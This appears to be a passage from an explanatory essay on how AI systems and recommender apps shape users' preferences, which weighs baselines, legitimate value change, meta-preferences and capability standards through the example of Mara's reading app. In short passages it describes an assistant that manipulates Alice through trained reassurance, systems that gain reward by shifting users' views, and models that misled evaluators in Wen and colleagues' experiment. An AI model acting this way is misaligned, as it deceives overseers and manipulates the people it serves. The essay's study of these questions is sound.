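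Developers could deal with the friends in a similar way, by launching the app in some towns and not others. But this wouldn't help if a national magazine had dropped its essays. Once a system has changed the culture everybody lives in, there may be nobody left whose preferences show what people would have wanted without it.

A holdout also compares a system with a particular alternative. For example, Twitter's control group still used Twitter. The usual alternative to an algorithmic feed is a chronological one, which influences people in its own way. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that news outlets were much more dominant in Twitter's chronological feed, which was also open to a kind of spam that the algorithm kept out.

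### Mara before the app

Suppose the developers overcome all these difficulties and learn exactly how Mara would rate articles and clips, out of ten, in four situations. The last three columns show the average rating she would give in each situation to the items in three feeds.

| When Mara gives her ratings | Articles | Clips | 9 clips, 1 article | 5 of each | 1 clip, 9 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
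| At sign-up | 6 | 4 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| After a year of the app | 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| After a year without it | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| After a year with both on offer | 8 | 5 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.7 |

The app's feed of nine clips and one article is the best of the three by the ratings Mara gives after using it, and the worst by the ratings she gave at sign-up. If she had never installed the app, she wouldn't care which feed she got. If she had been offered both clips and articles, she would favour articles even more strongly than she did at sign-up.

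The four objectives also give different results. Initial reward favours the article feed. The natural-shift objective favours it early in the year and then gradually stops distinguishing between the feeds, as Mara's ratings would have moved to 5 and 5. The constrained objective rules out the app's feed because it changes her, but it also rules out offering her both, since that would leave her at 8 and 5. For ParetoUD, suppose inaction means an even mix of articles and clips from other sources. Mara as she was at sign-up would object to more clips, and the clip-lover she could become would object to more articles, so the app could offer only an even mix.

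Even the size of the app's influence depends on the baseline. After a year of the app, Mara's rating of clips is 4 points higher than at sign-up but only 3 points higher than it would have been without the app. Her rating of articles is 3 points lower than at sign-up, 2 points lower than without the app and 5 points lower than with both on offer. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences relative to a baseline. With a limit of 3 points on either rating, the app would pass against the no-app baseline and fail against the other two. They add that the right baseline depends on cultural and developmental context. A tutor that taught a child to love reading would have changed her a great deal compared with no tutor, but few parents would object.

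The central objection to all these baselines is that earlier influences shaped them too. Mara may have preferred articles at sign-up because her parents subscribed to two newspapers and their internet connection was too slow for video. In that case, her first ratings were already an adaptation to a lack of clips. If the app must respect those ratings, it protects preferences shaped by an old shortage from being changed by a new one.

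The objection is more serious when the earlier conditions were unjust. The women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh began to demand clean water only after a government programme. Without it, they would probably have wanted the same things as before. If those wants were the reference, the programme would look like interference, and officials could have justified leaving the village as it was.

Mara's preferences would still depend on her circumstances however many earlier influences we removed, such as the newspapers, her school and her parents. Removing the app shows only what she would have wanted under her other influences, some of which may have been worse than the app.

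A baseline still has a more limited use. The developers profit from the ratings their own feed produced, so they shouldn't be able to cite those ratings as proof that the feed is good. This is a reason to look for ratings the app didn't shape, even if the earlier ratings weren't correct.

Even for this purpose, developers have to decide what "without the app" means. Mara might have installed a rival app that left her rating articles at 2 and clips at 9. Compared with that, ratings of 3 and 8 make the app look slightly good for her interest in articles. If companies could choose the comparison after seeing the results, most could probably find one that made their app look good, so they should commit to a baseline in advance.

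### A wider choice as the baseline

Another response is to use the ratings Mara would give after a year with both articles and clips on offer, rather than look for a Mara whom nothing has influenced. If she then preferred articles, it couldn't be because she had no clips, and she would know both well. Some work on counterfactual baselines is already close to this idea. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues describe the ideal natural change as the change a person would undergo with direct access to all content and the ability to process it. No such person exists, so they used random recommendations.

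This baseline also doesn't assume that articles are better. Another user might have the same choice for a year and end up rating articles at 4 and clips at 9. Those ratings would support giving him more clips in a way that his ratings after a year of almost nothing but clips would not.

But somebody has to decide which options to include. A choice between articles and clips leaves out novels, radio and an evening with friends, and Mara might like articles because she has adapted to the lack of those. Offering equal numbers of each option doesn't make them equally easy to choose, because a clip takes less effort at eleven at night. If the app offered her everything, she couldn't look through it all, so something would have to determine what she saw first. A ranking algorithm would bring back the influence that the baseline was meant to exclude. A random selection would reflect the library's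 contents, so if nine items in ten were clips, she would again see about nine clips for every article.

Having a wide choice is also different from not having the system. For someone with no bookshop nearby and no money for subscriptions, the app may be the only source of a wide choice. Developers who use wide choice as the baseline are comparing their app with a better app, and they need to explain why preferences formed with more options deserve more weight. They can't say that such preferences are free of influence, because the wider feed would have shaped Mara's preferences too.

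The developers could at least find out whether the choice of baseline matters for their product. They could ask all new users for ratings at sign-up, then randomly assign them to the ordinary app, a waiting list, or a version with plenty of both articles and clips. A year later they would have averages for all four rows of the table, though friends who share clips would still be a problem. If the averages resembled Mara's ratings, only people who had used the ordinary app would prefer its feed, and the developers would struggle to defend it whichever baseline they chose. If people offered both rated articles at 5 and clips at 8, the feed would have support from users who could easily have chosen otherwise.

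## Could the way a preference was formed decide whether it counts?

Mara might rate clips 8 out of 10 because a friend showed her some brilliant ones, or because her app hid nearly everything else. A baseline measures how far her rating has moved, which could be the same in both cases. Many people would still trust her rating more in the first case. That suggests another way to choose reference preferences, by counting only those that developed in an acceptable way.

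### Two stories with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues gave Bob and Diana identical scores, so a system that uses only those scores must treat them alike. If it should nudge Diana to exercise but leave Bob alone, it must base that difference on something other than the scores.

Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on the model leaving out things that matter, such as the falsehood of conspiracy theories and the benefits of exercise, but they think developers would struggle to include everything relevant. Even a full list of outcomes might not capture the difference between convincing someone and tricking her, if both left her with the same opinion.

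In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order her fast food. If a doctor had told her that her health had improved, the later request would seem to deserve respect. But in the example, the assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries makes her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

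### Legitimate value change

Ammann (2023), in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, argues that an AI system should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), makes the same case by arguing that values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change. This standard rules out lock-in as well as manipulation. An app that held Mara to the tastes she had at sign-up would fail this standard if she had good reasons to outgrow them.

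The word "legitimate" comes from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because of how it took office, even if its policies are poor. Ammann similarly judges a change in values by how it happened, not by the values that result. Imagine that Daniel and Elsa both come to love jazz. Daniel took a class hoping to learn to enjoy it, and he could have dropped out at any time. Elsa joined a group that cut her off from anyone who questioned its taste. We can object to what happened to Elsa without objecting to jazz. On Ammann's account, the two cases differ in self-determination, which includes being able to correct the course of the change.

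It is less clear when a person needs that ability. In Heathwood's example, Steven takes a drug that cures his depression and makes him love cold weather. He may never be able to reverse the new taste, but he chose it knowing what the drug would do, and few people would call the taste illegitimate. Someone who signs a contract to bind her later self also chooses freely, but her later self may object and find that nobody has to listen.

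This account explains why a reasoned change differs from one that a system induced, but developers couldn't tell from Mara's ratings which kind had occurred. Tan and colleagues rely on the distinction but acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to draw it.

### Preferences about preferences

Daniel's change seems acceptable partly because he wanted it. Developers could therefore ask people which changes they want, and so learn their meta-preferences. The DR-MDP has no direct way to express these, since each reward function scores what the system does and not how the person changes. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the changes too. One way to do this is to add a second term to real-time reward:

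$$U = \sum_t \big[\, R_{\theta_t}(a_t) + M_{\theta_t}(\theta_t \to \theta_{t+1}) \,\big]$$

M is the score a person gives, in her present state of mind, to moving into the next state. This score could distinguish the two examples. Tired Diana may hate nudges but like the idea of feeling energised, so she might give that change +50. Natural Bob might give −1,000 to becoming a conspiracy theorist.

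But the extra term protects Bob only over short horizons. If the system always shows him conspiracy theories, its total reward over H steps is now 100H − 1,200, compared with 10H for leaving him alone, so influencing him yields more reward when H is 14 or more. To protect him at every horizon, his objection would have to work as a veto. Someone would then have to decide whether the veto belongs to Bob before or after the change, because once he is a conspiracy theorist, he may object just as strongly to changing back.

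### Moral change or noise?

Meta-preferences can show developers which changes people want, but not why their preferences have already changed. In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of those reasons in repeated choices. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two hypothetical patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would add, and whether they had committed violent crimes.

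Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the details in a different order so that participants wouldn't remember them. On average, participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the choice. They changed them more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Someone who saw a choice ten times and picked the same patient eight times counted as changing their answer 20% of the time.

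The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session to see how much weight the person gave each detail. The models were slightly less similar when the sessions were further apart. Splitting participants at the median on both measures produced four groups.

| Repeated answers | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied increasingly on the details that mattered most to them |
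| Stable | Changing | 49 | The same, but they began by weighing more details |
| Changing | Stable | 55 | They kept weighing many details in much the same way |
| Changing | Changing | 153 | They kept weighing many details, but the weights shifted a lot |

People who came to rely on fewer details may have done so because they were tired or because they had worked out what they cared about. An AI system should follow the change in the second case but probably ignore it in the first, and the choices could look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices and call for data on people's reasoning.

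The groups don't show how common real moral change is, because a split at the median puts about half the participants on the "changing" side however stable they are. Someone who answers erratically will also produce a different fitted model each time, so the group of 153 may contain a lot of noise. Answers that differ within one session are probably noise too, since few people revise their values while answering 60 questions. The difference between real change and noise matters in practice because individual models made more mistakes about the group of 153 than about the most stable group, by 16 percentage points for one common method.

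No AI system tried to influence anyone in this study, and such influence would make the reasons for a change even harder to identify. Asking people to explain their preferences would help only to a point, because most of Wu's participants didn't object when he attributed to them a choice they hadn't made. Developers could instead test whether a preference depends on the reason a person gives for it. If Mara says she prefers clips because they are just as informative, they could show her good evidence that they aren't. If her preference didn't weaken at all, something else was probably sustaining it.

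### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran would restrict what a system may do to people's preferences, so that less sorting is needed afterwards. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, lets a system pursue a person's well-being only in ways that meet five conditions. The last column of the table gives invented examples of how Mara's app might meet each condition and still turn her against articles.

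| Condition | What it requires | How the app could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little lasting conflict between her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values | She stops caring about depth, so clips no longer conflict with her values |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she doesn't reject what happened | She now likes clips and is glad |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far or too fast from a baseline | Her taste changes slowly and stays just within the limit |
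| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect her preferences don't grow | She knows the articles are good but no longer enjoys them |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it protects her future options | It is confident that she wants clips |

Reflective endorsement is especially weak against system-shaped feedback. If τ is everything that happened and θ_T is her state at the end, the condition is

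$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

where D measures her dissatisfaction and ε is the most the developers will tolerate. The app can satisfy this by changing θ_T. Kanwal and Tran mention that developers could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment, which would help if her approval soon faded.

Bounded influence limits the size of a change but not its cause. One excellent argument might change Mara's mind faster than the limit allows, while a year of hidden articles might not. The formula also compares average preferences:

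$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline policy and d is a measure of distance. Suppose Mara would rate clips 5 under the baseline, but the app would leave her rating them either 2 or 8, with equal probability. The average is still 5, so the measured influence is zero. Developers could avoid that problem by comparing the full range of likely outcomes.

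The epistemic integrity condition comes closest to separating reasoned changes from induced ones, because it concerns the beliefs behind a preference. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed what they wanted from it. The condition applies only to factual errors, so it doesn't rule out a system changing a taste without misleading anyone.

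They also model the algorithm's actions separately from the interface's design. It would help to know whether Mara's taste changed because the algorithm ranked clips first or because designers made clips play automatically. So far the proposal is theoretical. Kanwal and Tran leave the baselines and tolerances open and say that choosing them requires moral judgements.

### Following values without asking why they changed

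Some researchers worry more about systems that fail to keep up as people's values change. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 had built a widely used AI and given it the values of their time. Many people would now find those values repressive, and the system would have made those values harder to change.

Freedman's solution is a jury of reward models that can be updated easily. Developers first learn a small set of reward functions that capture the main ways in which people differ. Each juror is a list of weights on those functions, so adding a person requires only a few of her comparisons. For each question, the AI proposes several answers, every juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

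To test the idea, Freedman simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries and set by hand how much each group tended to care about six moral concerns, such as equality and respect for authority. With 20 comparisons per juror, the fitted models ordered between 86% and 91% of pairs of answers correctly. On gender equality and marriage, juries from the three centuries chose different answers. When a jury drew equally on all three centuries, two voting rules usually picked the sixteenth century's favourite and two picked the twentieth's. Freedman built the differences in values into the simulation, so these results illustrate the method and aren't evidence about history.

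A mathematical result limits how far the jury can fall behind the population. If values move by at most δ between rounds of data collection, and the jury includes everyone recruited in the last ω rounds, then

$$\text{distance from current values} \ \le \ \text{fitting error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

With yearly rounds and an 11-year window, jurors' answers are five years old on average, so the last term is 5δ. A one-year window reduces that term to zero.

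The formula in Freedman's method treats every change in values alike. If an app taught a whole country to prefer clips, an accurate jury would soon vote for clips. A longer window would slow this down, but it would equally slow the jury's response to a change people reached through argument. The method therefore addresses lock-in but does not determine whether the system caused the change it is following.

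### When people approve of what shaped them

Asking people whether their preferences formed acceptably may not settle whether those preferences count. Alice could say yes because her assistant's reassurance worked so well. If we then require that her approval also formed acceptably, we need another judgement about how it formed, and we can ask how that judgement formed too. Philosophers call this a regress. The questions either continue forever, return to a preference we already doubted, or stop at a standard that doesn't depend on her approval.

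Using the approval Alice gave before the assistant influenced her brings back the problems of baselines. Requiring her approval both before and after would rule out the soothing, but it would also rule out some good changes. For example, Charlie, who uses the therapy chatbot, might at first reject any attempt to question his unhealthy patterns of thought.

The regress isn't peculiar to AI. Someone whose parents taught her to value open debate may approve of her upbringing for that reason, and this hardly shows that her upbringing was no better than indoctrination. The strength of her approval as evidence depends on how much more often people approve of a process that helped them than of one that harmed them. If 95% would approve in either case, their approval would be no evidence that the process was good. If 80% would approve when it had helped and 30% when it had harmed them, approval would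 be about 2.7 times as likely after a good process as after a bad one. But to estimate such figures, we need some measure of help and harm besides approval.

### Conditions that others can check

One way to stop the regress is to rely on facts about Mara's situation that others can check: whether the app disclosed its influence, whether her other options stayed open, whether she could leave, and whether she heard from rival sources.

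Disclosure deals with influence that works only while a person is unaware of it. The app could tell Mara that it ranks some clips first because they keep people watching. Naming the source alone may do little, as Cheng and colleagues found when they told people that a flattering reply came from an AI. Telling people the purpose of the influence might work better, but Mara could know why the app plays another clip and still be too tired at eleven at night to stop.

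Whether options stay open depends on how easily people can find and use them, as well as on the size of the library. Ten thousand articles are of little use to Mara if she has to scroll past forty clips to find one. Developers could measure how long users take to find a good article when asked to. They would also have to consider whether a year of clips had made long articles harder for her to finish, because she might then be unable to make real use of an option the app still offers.

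An exit should let people stop using the system and undo what it changed. On X, that would mean offering to restore the list of accounts a user followed before she switched the algorithm on. Even with an easy exit, people who stay may not be content. In the trial of chatbot companions, some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

Rival sources make it harder for one system to control what a person knows. If Mara also reads a newspaper and has friends who can't stand clips, but still prefers clips, the app is less likely to be the only reason. This holds only if the sources are independent, because five apps that all train on viewing time would probably push her in the same direction.

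A preference can meet all four conditions and still have a bad history. Many smokers have read the warnings, can buy other things, are legally free to quit, and have heard criticism of smoking. And a child may learn to love music from the only piano teacher in town, with no rival source and little chance to leave, yet nobody should discount her love of it. The conditions are therefore better as reasons to give a preference more or less weight than as a test it must pass.

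These conditions also rest on the value judgment that people should be able to revise what they want. We can defend that judgment without asking what anyone approves of. A person who didn't know which values she would start with would have reason to want that ability, because she might start with bad ones. Someone who had joined a strict religious order for life might disagree. But these conditions don't become easier for the app to meet just because Mara has grown fond of it, as a standard based on approval would.

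### Norms for the system's role

Tan and colleagues argue that preferences are evidence of people's values and shouldn't be the target of alignment. They think each system should instead follow standards suited to its role. A good assistant, for example, doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It respects her values even when a request conflicts with them, and it refuses to help her harm others.

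They point out that much of RLHF already works this way. Labellers often judge how well an answer follows instructions or whether it is truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. This could make feedback less sensitive to changes in taste. A year of clips might change Mara's answer to "Which did you enjoy more?" but barely affect her answer to "Which explains the subject more accurately?" But it wouldn't prevent deception. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators were judging correctness, and the trained models still misled them.

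Suitable standards for a reading app might resemble a librarian's: keep a varied collection, help people find what they ask for, and don't hide the long books. But the developers could say their app is for entertainment and so should meet looser standards. Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, and they expect this to be easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. They would sometimes give extra weight to the views of the people a system is most likely to harm, who may also know most about the harm.

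The problem of shaped preferences returns here, because the negotiators may have used such systems for years. If real agreement isn't possible, Tan and colleagues would use the norms people would hypothetically agree on, which brings back many of the difficulties of idealised preferences. Their ideal assistant also lets a person's values grow in "normatively acceptable" ways. They cite Ammann for this, so we can't work out which ways are acceptable from the assistant's role alone.

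### What people are able to do

A capability standard would measure what Mara can do, whatever she now wants. Nussbaum proposed hers for governments, but developers could use the same idea. They could test whether new users can find a long article, follow its argument and finish it, then repeat the test a year later and compare the results with those of people still on the waiting list. If the app had weakened these abilities, its users' contentment wouldn't excuse the loss. But the standard would give no reason to object if Mara could still read long articles and chose not to.

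Kanwal and Tran's empowerment condition suggests a way to measure part of this. Researchers often measure empowerment by how much a person's actions determine what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action reliably leads to a different outcome, a person who can choose among n outcomes has log₂ n bits of control. Mara would have 3 bits if she could choose among eight kinds of reading, and 1 bit if she could choose between two. She would have none if the app showed her the same feed whatever she chose.

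But eight nearly identical feeds of clips would also count as 3 bits. Someone has to decide which differences are worth protecting, and people's preferences are an obvious guide. For the most important abilities, people could use a list like Nussbaum's, but they would still have to agree on it, and it may not cover smaller matters. Few people mind having lost the ability to do long division in their heads, and some might feel the same about reading for an hour.

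### Deliberation and the charge of paternalism

The philosopher Serene Khader combines a standard of well-being with the judgement of the people concerned. Her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) discusses development workers who suspect that women have adapted to deprivation. For Khader, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it developed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and the person would probably change it after examining it and living in better conditions.

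A development worker can't establish all of this by observation. The first two signs justify suspicion, which the worker should then discuss with the woman. She may explain that she made a sensible trade-off between bad options, in which case she needs better options rather than different preferences. This approach would also accept Amy's love of tennis, even though her parents forced her to play, because it does her no harm.

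Developers could discuss the app in a similar way with heavy users, people who had given it up and people who had never tried it. They would also need to put articles back for a while, because they can't learn from talking alone what users would want in better conditions. Under Khader's standard, a taste for clips would rarely be a problem, because it seldom threatens anyone's basic flourishing. The standard would matter more for someone who had stopped sleeping or had no one left to talk to except a chatbot.

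All these standards are open to the objection that they are paternalistic, meaning that they interfere with someone for her own good against her wishes. Carroll and colleagues raise this objection even about Diana, who may have every right to stay on her sofa without an AI trainer bothering her. The objection would be strong if developers removed Mara's clips because they thought articles were better for her. It is much weaker against a rule that articles must be easy to find, because that rule restricts the developers and leaves her free to watch what she likes.

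Such a rule has drawbacks. Every article at the top of the feed takes a place that a clip could have had, and the people who write the standards may simply look down on clips. It would help to involve users in writing the rules and to let them turn off the extra articles. If Mara tried the articles for a month and then switched them off, the developers should accept her decision, even if they still had doubts about how she came to prefer clips.
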